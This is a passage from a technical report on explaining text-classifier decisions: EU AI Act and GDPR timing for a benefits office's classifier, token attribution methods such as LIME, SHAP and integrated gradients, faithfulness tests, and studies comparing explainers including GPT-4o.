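The GDPR duties already apply, but most of the AI Act duties described above do not. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. It took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the high-risk duties were due to start.

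Under the revised text published by the Council of the EU (2026), Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but for systems intended for public authorities the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. The benefits office could apparently install its classifier in November 2027 and, if it doesn't significantly change the design, have until August 2030 to comply.

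The date for Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX of the Act, which contains the article, and the general starting date, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, is still 2 August 2026. But the right exists only if the system is high-risk, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The more natural reading is that claimants cannot use Article 86 before then, although a court might disagree.

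### Would highlighted words be enough?

Suppose the office adds attributions, and they highlight "I help at the library" as the words that lowered the score most. If the score counts as the decision, Article 15 entitles the claimant to more than a copy of her letter with those words highlighted. She would not learn from that copy that the classifier compared her letter with patterns in past files, or that low-scored claims rarely succeed.

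A short written account could do better. The office might tell her that the program rated her claim 0.22, that the sentence about the library lowered the rating most, and that without it the rating would have been 0.58. This is close to what the CJEU suggested, provided that someone has run the classifier on the letter without that sentence. The suggestion suits credit scoring better than free text, though, because a company can state what would have happened if CK had lived at another address, whereas deleting a true sentence from a letter doesn't change the claimant's circumstances. Still, she would know to contest the weight given to that sentence, since helping out on good days hardly proves that she isn't disabled.

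If the caseworker made the decision herself and Article 86 applies, highlighting is even less adequate, because the office must explain the main elements of the decision, including the caseworker's own reasons. She may have refused the claim because of something in the medical report, and highlighted words in the letter would not show that.

Highlighting could count as one of the interpretation tools that Article 14 mentions. If it is faithful, it would prompt the caseworker to ask whether occasional volunteering matters under the eligibility rules. It would not show her how often the classifier is wrong or for which kinds of claim, so it could not satisfy Article 14 by itself. It might also increase the automation bias that Article 14 addresses, since some experiments have found that explanations make people more likely to accept wrong outputs.

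## How is each word's contribution to a score calculated?

Before the benefits office can highlight "I help at the library", software has to calculate an attribution for every token in the letter. Different methods can give different results, even on whether a word raised or lowered the score. Most of these differences come from how each method defines "contribution" when words affect the score jointly, which an example with two words can show.

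Suppose a classifier that looks for randomised trials reads the sentence "This was not a randomised trial." Taking out "not", "randomised" or both still leaves a grammatical sentence, and the classifier gives the four versions these invented scores:

| Sentence | Score for "randomised trial" |
|---|---|
| "This was a trial." | 0.3 |
| "This was a randomised trial." | 0.9 |
| "This was not a trial." | 0.3 |
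| "This was not a randomised trial." | 0.2 |

On its own, "randomised" raises the score a lot and "not" has no effect, but together they lower it to slightly below its starting value. The final score of 0.2 is sensible. The reviewer wants to know how much each word contributed to it.

### Attention weights

The cheapest attributions are the self-attention weights, which the classifier has already calculated. The weight of token *j* in the average that updates token *i* is

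a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

where *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors and *d* is their length. Explanation tools usually take the weights that CLS gives to the other tokens in the last layer, averaged over the 12 sets of weights that standard BERT calculates there. A variant called attention rollout multiplies the weights of all the layers together, to trace influence back to the original tokens.

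In the example, the average weight might be 0.30 on "randomised" and 0.20 on "not", with the rest on other tokens. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show that "not" lowered the score. They also apply to vectors that earlier layers have mixed, so nobody can tell how much of the 0.30 belongs to "randomised" and how much to "not".

Some large attention weights mean very little. In *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) studied BERT models that rank search results. They confirmed that attention to the separator token, which marks the end of a piece of text, is often a "no-op", meaning that it leaves the result largely unchanged. CLS seems to play a similar role in the early and middle layers. Researchers still dispute whether attention weights count as explanations at all.

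### Leaving one word out

A more direct approach is to remove a word, run the classifier again and subtract:

contribution of word *i* = f(x) − f(x without *i*)

This gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 for "randomised" and 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 for "not". *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied the idea to words, phrases and the internal parts of networks. It also used cases where removing something improved the model's decision, since these point to words the model should not have relied on.

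The calculation takes one run per token plus one for the full text, so at most 513 runs for the McMaster classifiers, which accept 512 tokens. This is practical for a single document that a reviewer has opened, but perhaps not for a whole queue.

Leave-one-out underestimates contributions when a text repeats the same information. Suppose an abstract has "randomised" in its title and "randomly assigned" in its methods, and it scores 0.9 with either or both phrases and 0.3 with neither. Removing either phrase alone leaves the score at 0.9, so each gets a contribution of 0, even though together they raise the score by 0.6. Abstracts often repeat their main points, so this is a serious weakness for screening.

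### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes many combinations of words instead of one word at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* The software makes up to several thousand copies of the text with random words missing and gets the classifier's score for each. It then looks for a simple formula that predicts those scores from the words that are present:

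g(z) = b + w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2 + …

Here z_i is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight w_i is the word's attribution. LIME picks a limited number of words, so that a person can take in the result, and chooses their weights to make

Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²

as small as possible. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) makes copies count for less the further they are from the original text. *D* is a measure of distance, and the user sets σ, which controls how quickly distant copies lose influence.

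The example has only four versions, so LIME can use them all. If each word removed cuts a version's influence to a quarter, the best-fitting formula is about 0.75 + 0.04 for "randomised" − 0.56 for "not". If each word removed cuts it to a tenth instead, the contributions are −0.04 for "randomised" and −0.64 for "not". The sign for "randomised" changes because of a LIME setting that is unrelated to the classifier. The more influence LIME gives the nearest versions, the closer its results are to the leave-one-out numbers.

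The formula also fits badly. The first version predicts 0.75 for a sentence with neither word, but the true score is 0.3. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the text being explained. They suggest measuring how well the formula fits and showing the user the result, which seems like the least a tool should do.

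LIME has two other weaknesses. It chooses at random which words to delete from each copy, so a second run can give somewhat different numbers. Its usual setting for text also deletes either every occurrence of a word or none, so "blind" gets one number even if an abstract uses it once for the assessors and once for the patients.

LIME can still reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain an older type of classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. The words LIME highlighted included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

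### Shapley values

The explanation method SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), adds the words one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages each word's changes over every possible order. It is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the words as the members and the change in the score as the earnings.

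| Order of arrival | Change from "randomised" | Change from "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "Randomised" first | 0.3 to 0.9: +0.6 | 0.9 to 0.2: −0.7 |
| "Not" first | 0.3 to 0.2: −0.1 | 0.3 to 0.3: 0 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.35 |

The two averages add up to −0.10, the change from 0.3 with neither word to 0.2 with both. For a text with *n* words, the general formula is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

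where the sum covers every set *S* of the other words. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* arrive before word *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each word a number, called its attribution, and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. The attributions plus the starting score equal the text's score. A missing word gets an attribution of 0. If the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every combination of words, its attribution doesn't fall. The proof assumes that the score of a text with missing words is already defined, but for a transformer, people have to choose how to define it.

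They also showed how LIME's procedure can produce Shapley values, by replacing its rule for weighting the copies with

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where *k* is the number of words present and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the version with no words, which forces the formula to match both scores exactly. In the example, the formula has to start at 0.3 and end at 0.2, and the best fit for the two remaining versions gives +0.25 and −0.35.

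The main difficulty is the amount of computation. Each word can be present or absent, so *n* words make 2^n versions, and a sentence of 20 words has more than a million. Software can use a sample of the versions instead, which introduces some random error. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, also raised the concern that many of the versions are unlike anything the model saw in training, so its scores for them may not mean much.

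For long texts, the SHAP software library offers a partition method, which works through a hierarchy of word groups. For example, it might divide an abstract into halves, measure the effect of the first half with the second half present and again with it hidden, and average the two results. It then splits the first half in two and measures each part in the same way, keeping the second half either wholly present or wholly hidden. It continues splitting groups until it reaches single tokens. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for grouped inputs.

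With two-way splits of equal size, the number of runs grows with the square of the text's length instead of doubling with every word. The user can also cap the number of runs, as *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) notes, which makes the method explore fewer groups. Wider splits take more computation because the work at each level grows as 2^K for *K* groups, according to SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*. A paragraph of 12 sentences would therefore need about 4,000 combinations at that level alone. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) uses paragraphs, sentences and words as its levels and relies on sampling to keep the computation manageable.

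A drawback of the partition method is that the grouping affects the calculated contributions. If the hierarchy puts "not" and "randomised" in different groups, the method tests "randomised" only with the whole of the other group present or hidden, and other words in that group can make the effect of "not" harder to isolate. A hierarchy that follows the grammar should help, but cutting a text into equal halves can easily split a phrase.

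### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed an alternative that removes no words. It uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when one of the input numbers changes slightly. Gradients are easy to get because neural network software already calculates them during training.

The gradient at the finished text is a poor attribution by itself. If an abstract contains so much evidence that its score has levelled off near 1, a slight change to any one word makes almost no difference, and every word's gradient is close to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moving to the real text in a straight line. It adds up the gradients along the way:

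IG_i = Σ_j (x_ij − x′_ij) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_ij dα

Here x_ij is number *j* in the input vector of token *i*, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real text. Each small step along the line changes the output by the sum of the changes due to each input number. The attributions therefore add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

In the example, let *r* and *n* be the strengths of "randomised" and "not", each between 0 and 1, and suppose the score is 0.3 + 0.6r − 0.7r²n. This formula gives the right score for all four sentences. Along the straight line, *r* and *n* both equal α, so the gradient for "randomised" is 0.6 − 1.4α² and the gradient for "not" is −0.7α². Their averages over the line are +0.13 and −0.23, which again add up to −0.10.

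If r² in the formula becomes r, the four sentences keep their scores, but the integrated gradients attributions change to +0.25 and −0.35, the same as the Shapley values. Integrated gradients therefore depends on how the model behaves on inputs that aren't real texts, where a vector lies partway between a baseline and a word.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points, and Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to the required total. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) ran this check on a BERT model that classified film reviews. The attributions missed the total by 0.304 with 50 points and by 0.055 with 250.

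The straight-line path is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then gave four other sets of conditions that each single out the method. These results make integrated gradients a principled choice, but a user who prefers other conditions can reasonably prefer another method.

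Enguehard objected that moving every word at once passes through sentences with no clear meaning, and proposed moving one word at a time while the others stay fixed. Before a final rescaling, each word's attribution then equals the full text's score minus the score with that word masked, which gives −0.1 and −0.7 in the example. The method is therefore in effect a slow way to calculate leave-one-out totals. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) measured an average of 0.45 seconds per short text for the ordinary version and 4.66 seconds for the one-word-at-a-time version.

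Integrated gradients can also divide a prediction among large blocks of input instead of single words. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes a model of court cases that combines clerks' notes with structured data. The average attribution was 111 for the notes, 42 for the case data and 19 for prior charges. The notes also mattered most in experiments that removed inputs. Different methods may give more similar results for large blocks than for single words, because fewer of the important interactions are between blocks.

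### Why the methods disagree about "randomised"

| Method | "Randomised" | "Not" | What the number measures | Runs of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.30 | 0.20 | Share of the last average taken from that position | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | −0.1 | −0.7 | Change in the score due to the word, with all the others present | One per token, plus 1 |
| LIME, influence falling to a quarter | +0.04 | −0.56 | The word's weight in a simple formula for similar texts | Up to thousands |
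| Shapley values | +0.25 | −0.35 | Average change when the word arrives, over all orders | 2^n, or about n² with partition |
| Integrated gradients | +0.13 | −0.23 | The word's share of the change along a line from the baseline | 20 to 300, with gradients |

Leave-one-out compares the full sentence with the same sentence minus "randomised". Both versions contain "not", and in that context "randomised" lowers the score by 0.1. The Shapley calculation averages this effect with the effect when "not" is absent, where "randomised" raises the score by 0.6, so the result is positive. The sign therefore depends on whether the explanation should take into account "This was a randomised trial", a sentence that does not appear in the original text.

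The right method depends on what the reviewer wants to know. Leave-one-out is the right choice for finding out what the score would be without a particular word. It also works for whole sentences, as in the finding that the benefits claim would have scored 0.58 without the sentence about the library. Shapley values are misleading for this purpose. A reviewer who sees a Shapley value of +0.25 for "randomised" might expect the score to fall by 0.25 without the word, but that would make it −0.05, which is impossible. The score actually rises to 0.3.

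Of the three methods, only leave-one-out gives a misleading account of where the score came from. Its numbers add up to −0.8, although the two words together changed the score by only −0.1. Shapley values and integrated gradients both add up to the correct total.

A trial specialist would say that the classifier treated "not randomised" as a unit. Neither pair of numbers shows this, because one number per word can't express it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), covers extensions that give combinations of words their own numbers. One of them, the Shapley–Taylor index, would give +0.6 to "randomised", 0 to "not" and −0.7 to the pair. This is much easier to understand, but a text of 512 tokens has about 131,000 pairs, so a tool could show only a selection of them.

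The methods also often disagree in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method rests on assumptions about what a missing input is and what to compare the text with, and that users should report those assumptions along with the highlights. An evidence service could do this in a line or two under the abstract.

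### What stands in for a missing word

The scores in the example came from deleting words and closing the gap. Many tools replace the words with placeholders instead. SHAP's text tool lets the user choose the placeholder and can merge consecutive placeholders into one.

A common choice is the mask token, which marked the hidden words BERT learned to guess in its initial training. But a model that guesses well may partly restore the word the tool removed. If the mask token replaces "not" in "This was not a randomised trial", one obvious guess is "not". Suppose the sentence scores 0.7 with "not" masked, compared with 0.9 with it deleted, and the other scores stay the same. Leave-one-out then gives −0.5 for "not" instead of −0.7, and the Shapley values shrink to +0.15 for "randomised" and −0.25 for "not".

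Changing the baseline can matter even more. If the baseline is "This was a randomised trial" instead of "This was a trial", "randomised" gets 0, because it is in both sentences, and "not" gets the whole −0.7. These attributions explain why the sentence scored lower than an ordinary report of a randomised trial, and a reviewer puzzled by a low score may well have that comparison in mind. Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline has the same effect in a model that multiplies two numbers.

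Sundararajan and colleagues recommended using a baseline of zeros for integrated gradients on text and checking that the model's output there is near zero. This advice is hard to follow with two labels whose scores sum to 1, because a baseline that scores near 0 for "sound" scores near 1 for "not sound". Showing the baseline's score makes more sense. If the baseline for the knee-pain abstract scored 0.60, the attributions would explain only the rise from 0.60 to 0.83.

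Researchers have compared baselines and reached different conclusions. Enguehard found that the mask token worked much better than the padding token, which fills up short texts. Masking the 20% of words that integrated gradients ranked highest changed BERT's prediction on film reviews by 0.345 with the mask baseline and 0.235 with the padding baseline. A larger change suggests that the method found words that mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also uses the mask token, on the grounds that masks appeared constantly in its model's training, so the model treats them as missing information.

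Aghababaei and colleagues found the reverse with a RoBERTa-based model that measures how far a text expresses goals and the ability to achieve them. The mask baseline did worst on the same kind of test, though the differences were small. They chose a baseline of zeros.

Text length may be part of the reason. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model's output for inputs containing only mask tokens or only padding tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding, so masks were much closer to neutral. With one token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither was close to neutral.

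A developer probably has to test baselines, along with other settings, on the classifier being explained. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) compared eight versions of integrated gradients, which combined two baselines, two step counts, and two outputs to explain (the score or the logit).

### From tokens to highlighted words

Attribution methods assign values to tokens, which can be smaller than the words a reviewer reads. If the classifier splits "randomised" into "random" and "ised", the tool might calculate +0.30 for the first piece and −0.05 for the second. Aghababaei and colleagues add the pieces together, which gives +0.25 and keeps the total right. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) takes the highest value among the pieces, which gives +0.30. That is reasonable for picking out important words, but the values no longer add up to the change in the score. Methods that remove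 words should probably remove all the pieces together, since removing "ised" alone leaves "random", which means something else.

Software also simplifies the attributions before displaying them. Aghababaei and colleagues noticed that "not" received most of the attribution in "not lazy", so they used the sentence's grammar to group such words and add up their attributions. For "not randomised", this would give a single total of −0.10, which is accurate but hides the strength of the two opposing effects.

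They also set to zero any attribution whose sign differs from the overall result, and drop those below the average, to make the display easier to read. This seems like a mistake when a reviewer is deciding whether to overrule a label, because it hides the evidence against that label. The usual SHAP display colours words that raised the output red and words that lowered it blue, so evidence on both sides stays visible.

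### Explaining a place in the queue

An editor who only has time to read the top hundred abstracts may ask why another ranked 140th. Attributions for its score aren't enough to explain its rank, which also depends on the other abstracts' scores. It is better to compare it with a particular abstract, such as the one ranked 100th, and explain the difference between their scores.

Shapley values and integrated gradients make this fairly easy, because the attributions for a difference between two scores are the difference between the attributions. If A′ and B′ are the baselines for documents A and B, then

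f(A) − f(B) = (sum of A's attributions) − (sum of B's attributions) + [f(A′) − f(B′)]

The last term is zero if both baselines have the same score. It may not be zero if the tool masks every word and the documents differ in length. When it isn't, the tool should show it to the editor as a separate item.

Suppose text A, "This was not a randomised trial", scores 0.2 and text B, "This was a randomised trial", scores 0.9. With "This was a trial" as the baseline, the Shapley values for A are +0.25 for "randomised" and −0.35 for "not", while "randomised" has a value of +0.60 in B. A's score is 0.70 lower than B's. Half of that difference comes from "not", and the other half comes from "randomised", which is in both texts but raises A's score by less. If B were the baseline instead, "not" would account for the whole difference. That explanation is clearer, but it only works when two texts match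 almost word for word, which abstracts from different trials rarely do.

Near the top of a queue, it is better to explain logits than scores. Scores of 0.998 and 0.999 differ by only 0.001, and the words' contributions to that difference would add up to the same tiny amount. The corresponding logits differ by 0.69 and rank the documents in the same order. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* makes a similar conversion from scores to logits before calculating attributions for a text classifier.

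Some rankers score a document by reading it together with a search query. For these, the tool can keep the query fixed and mask only the document, so that the attributions describe the document. It should also show negative attributions. Vast and colleagues found that MiniLM, one of the three models they studied, seems to rely on signs of irrelevance rather than relevance. Such a model could rank a document highly because it contains few signs of irrelevance, and highlighting only the words that raised the score would miss that reason.

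### Explainers trained on human rationales

The methods so far calculate attributions from the classifier alone. ExpNet, which Mihaila introduced in January 2026, learns from examples of words that people consider important. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, 12 for how much CLS attends to the token and 12 for the reverse. A network with one small hidden layer turns these into a number between 0 and 1, and ExpNet highlights the token if the number is above 0.5.

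ExpNet is trained to predict rationales, which are the words marked as reasons for a text's label. People marked the rationales in a set of hateful and offensive posts. For film reviews and sentences with grammatical errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training examples and people marked the test examples. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of these three tasks at a time and tested it on the third. Its F1 score for matching the words people chose was between 0.40 and 0.47, compared with 0.35 to 0.40 for the best of 13 other methods.

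It was also fast, explaining 13.9 texts per second, compared with 1.07 for Shapley values, 0.20 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for LIME. Plain attention weights were faster, at 19.2 texts per second.

These results show that ExpNet is good at producing plausible explanations. In "This was not a randomised trial", most people would mark "not" and "randomised", so a well-trained ExpNet should highlight both, but it would not show whether each word raised or lowered the score. ExpNet's output depends partly on the classifier because it uses the classifier's attention, but ExpNet is trained to agree with people, without testing which words change the score. It would therefore tend to leave out a shortcut such as "usual care", which trial specialists would not have marked.

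Mihaila trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that BERT had classified correctly. ExpNet can also produce highlights for wrong labels, which are the ones a reviewer most needs to catch, but the study provides no evidence about the quality of those highlights.

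## How can we test whether highlighted words drove the score?

ExpNet's results measured plausibility. To find out whether the highlighted words affected the classifier's score, we have to change the text and run the classifier again. Most tests of faithfulness work this way.

### Removing the highlighted words, or everything else

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) proposed two measures now in wide use. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the highlighted words are removed. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain.

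comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted words alone)

Suppose a tool highlights "randomly assigned", "blind" and "usual care" in the knee-pain abstract, which scored 0.83 for "sound". The score is 0.41 without those words and 0.78 with only them. Comprehensiveness is 0.83 − 0.41 = 0.42, and sufficiency is 0.83 − 0.78 = 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, so this tool does well on both.

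Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both needed because a text can repeat the same evidence. If an abstract has "randomised" in its title and "randomly assigned" in its methods, and either is enough for a high score, highlighting only the title word can give a sufficiency near 0, which is good, and a comprehensiveness of 0, which is bad. The highlighted word is enough to produce the score, but so is "randomly assigned", which the tool left out.

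Both results also depend on how many words the tool highlights. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) reduces this problem by removing words in order of importance and averaging the falls:

AOPC = (1/K) · Σ_i [f(x) − f(x without the top i words)]

where *K* is the number of steps. If removing the three phrases one after another takes the score from 0.83 to 0.65, 0.50 and 0.41, the falls are 0.18, 0.33 and 0.42, and the AOPC is 0.31. Suppose another tool ranks the same phrases in the opposite order, and the score goes to 0.76, 0.62 and 0.41. Its AOPC is only 0.23, because it put the most influential phrase last.

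AOPC depends only on the order of the attributions. A tool could give "usual care" an attribution of +0.60 or +0.06, and the AOPC would be the same as long as the ranking didn't change. A good AOPC is therefore no evidence that the attributions are the right size.

### Why matching human rationales is a different test

DeYoung and colleagues also assembled seven datasets in which people had marked rationales, to compare faithfulness with plausibility. The table gives their results for a BERT-based classifier of film reviews. The agreement score is higher when a method ranks the words people marked above the rest. The other two columns are averages over several cut-offs.

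| Method | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME's word ranking matched human judgments only slightly better than a random order did, yet its top words had the largest effect on the score. Attention matched human judgments best but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods, both on this dataset and on each of the other six.

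The people who marked the rationales chose words that would justify the label to a reader, without knowing how the classifier worked. If the classifier relies on "usual care", a faithful method will rank that phrase first and score lower on agreement with people than an unfaithful method that highlights "randomly assigned". Measuring agreement with people therefore penalises a method for exposing a shortcut, even though reviewers most need a faithful explanation when the classifier relies on one.

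Low agreement is also ambiguous, as in the human rights court study, because either the classifier or the attribution method could be at fault. Agreement is still worth measuring if the highlights are only meant to help a reader find relevant passages quickly.

### The dispute over attention

Many researchers had treated attention weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation*. They used a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top.

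They first compared attention with other measures of importance. On film reviews, attention's rank correlation averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out results, where 1 would mean identical rankings. On newsgroup messages about hockey and baseball, both correlations were below 0.15.

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights of trained models while keeping everything else fixed. One model gave a negative film review a score of 0.01 for "positive", with much of its attention on "waste". They found a very different set of weights, concentrated on "was", that also produced 0.01. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed this score by only 0.006. They argued that highlighting "waste" as the reason was misleading if the model would have given the same score while attending to "was". In some cases, notably hospital notes of patients with diabetes, a few words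 clearly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention off them did change the score.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlations but rejected the second experiment. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so replacing the weights one text at a time produces combinations no trained model would use. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that finding another possible explanation doesn't make the first one false.

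"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed better tests of whether attention explains a model's scores. One test gave every word the same attention weight. On news topics this hardly changed the F1 (0.960 instead of 0.964), so the model didn't need attention there, and that dataset couldn't show whether attention explains the scores. Another test trained a whole new model to match the original's scores while making its attention as different as possible. This worked on film reviews, where the new model's F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original.

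They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that looks at every word in isolation. Its F1 was 0.905 with the original model's attention, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the new model's attention. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. But Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that alternative weights like the new model's should make researchers wary of treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. In their view, whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants the explanation to be plausible or faithful.

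Later work mostly moved away from attention for this purpose. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered when other methods are designed to do that. Gradients account for the whole calculation from input to output, whereas attention weights describe only one stage. They also cited a method for training models to put little attention on words that the models demonstrably rely on.

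The case against attention is weaker for some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training one model to imitate another while using different attention did not work for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The earlier results still hold for classifying single documents. They come from BiLSTMs, so they don't directly prove anything about BERT, but BERT's twelve layers mix the words at least as thoroughly. A vendor that shows reviewers attention weights should at least be able to show how the score changes without the highlighted words.

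### The McMaster study

SHAP and integrated gradients, which both divide a change in the score among the words, are more likely to be faithful. Zhou and colleagues compared them in June 2026 on a McMaster classifier fine-tuned from BioLinkBERT, a BERT model for biomedical text.

The test used 200 articles, 40 from each of five datasets, spread evenly over ten bands of the classifier's score. The sample therefore had far more uncertain cases than a service would normally see. The classifier labelled 70.5% of these articles correctly, compared with 87.9% of the full validation set.

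The researchers also tried GPT-4o as an explainer, letting it mask tokens and see the classifier's new scores. It first masked each token separately, then masked 10 to 30 combinations of tokens in each of ten rounds, and finally gave every token an attribution. In one version GPT-4o saw the tokens and McMaster's criteria for a sound trial, and in the other it saw only the tokens' positions.

The standard AOPC assumes that every important word raised the score. Zhou and colleagues adapted it by masking words with positive attributions and counting falls in the score, and separately masking words with negative attributions and counting rises.

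| Explainer | AOPC, all tokens | Positive attributions | Negative attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

With SHAP or integrated gradients, masking tokens moved the score by an average of about 0.22 in the direction the attributions predicted. The difference between the two methods is well within the margin of error. GPT-4o did much worse. Masking the tokens to which it gave negative attributions tended to lower the score instead of raising it, as the attributions predicted it would. GPT-4o treated "pilot" as a sign of a sound trial, while according to the other two methods the word lowered the score.

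GPT-4o had plenty of information, since it tested several hundred masked versions of a text, at about $1 per article, while SHAP needed only 86 for a 512-token text. The results were similar when the researchers counted only articles the classifier labelled correctly. Newer LLMs might do better, but an institution would need to test them before showing their attributions to reviewers.

However, the two successful methods often disagreed. Across 80,901 tokens, the correlation between their attributions was 0.367, so one method's attributions accounted for only about 13% of the variation in the other's. The rank correlation was 0.275.

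A reviewer shown SHAP's highlights could therefore have seen noticeably different highlights if the service had used integrated gradients, and the AOPC results give no reason to prefer either method. The correlation covers every token, including many that hardly matter, so it doesn't show how often the top few words differ. Another study, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compares four methods' explanations of the same BERT score for a film-review sentence. One method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word, two ranked it lowest, and one ranked it in the middle.

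Zhou and colleagues consider both SHAP and integrated gradients suitable to use alongside a classifier. The case is stronger for auditing the classifier than for explaining individual articles. Averaged over many articles, both methods identified sensible words such as "randomly", "blind", "cohort" and "pilot". For a single article, a reviewer should treat a highlight as a suggestion about where to look. A useful tool would let her test the highlight directly by removing the highlighted sentence and seeing the new score.

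Some disagreement between attribution methods is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey cite a mathematical result that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements together. They conclude that the question of which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually badly posed. Their conclusion is convincing when both methods pass the same tests, but it would be a poor defence of GPT-4o's attributions.

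### Texts the classifier has never seen

Removing words can produce strange texts. Without its highlighted phrases, the knee-pain abstract begins, "We 212 adults with knee pain to supervised exercise or. Assessors to group measured pain at 12 weeks." Nothing like this appeared in the classifier's training data. As Bastings and Filippova point out, the score may fall because the text is odd, even if the missing words were unimportant. This problem probably affects sufficiency more, since the classifier gets only a few disconnected phrases.

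*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a developer could exploit this. The researchers added a detector that recognises when a tester has removed part of a text, so that the system can respond differently to altered texts. On a task about clinical trial reports, the comprehensiveness of attention rose from 0.13 to 0.61, and even that of randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65. The classifier's F1 on unaltered texts stayed at 58.2. A buyer therefore can't take high comprehensiveness as proof of faithfulness.

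Many testers replace words with the mask token instead of deleting them, which keeps the text's length and layout. But fine-tuning usually includes no mask tokens, so they may still be unfamiliar input for the classifier.

A more thorough remedy is to train the classifier on masked texts. The developer hides random words in some training documents and keeps the documents' labels. The classifier then learns to score texts with gaps, so a fall in its score is better evidence that the missing word mattered. But this produces a different classifier, so the institution has to check its accuracy. The institution also has to use the new classifier, because tests on it don't establish what the old one relied on.

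ROAR, a related method, removes the top-ranked words from the training documents and trains a new model on what remains. This shows whether the removed words contained useful information, but the new model can learn to use other clues. If "randomly assigned" is gone, the new model may rely on "randomised" in the title and remain accurate, even if the original classifier depended entirely on "randomly assigned".

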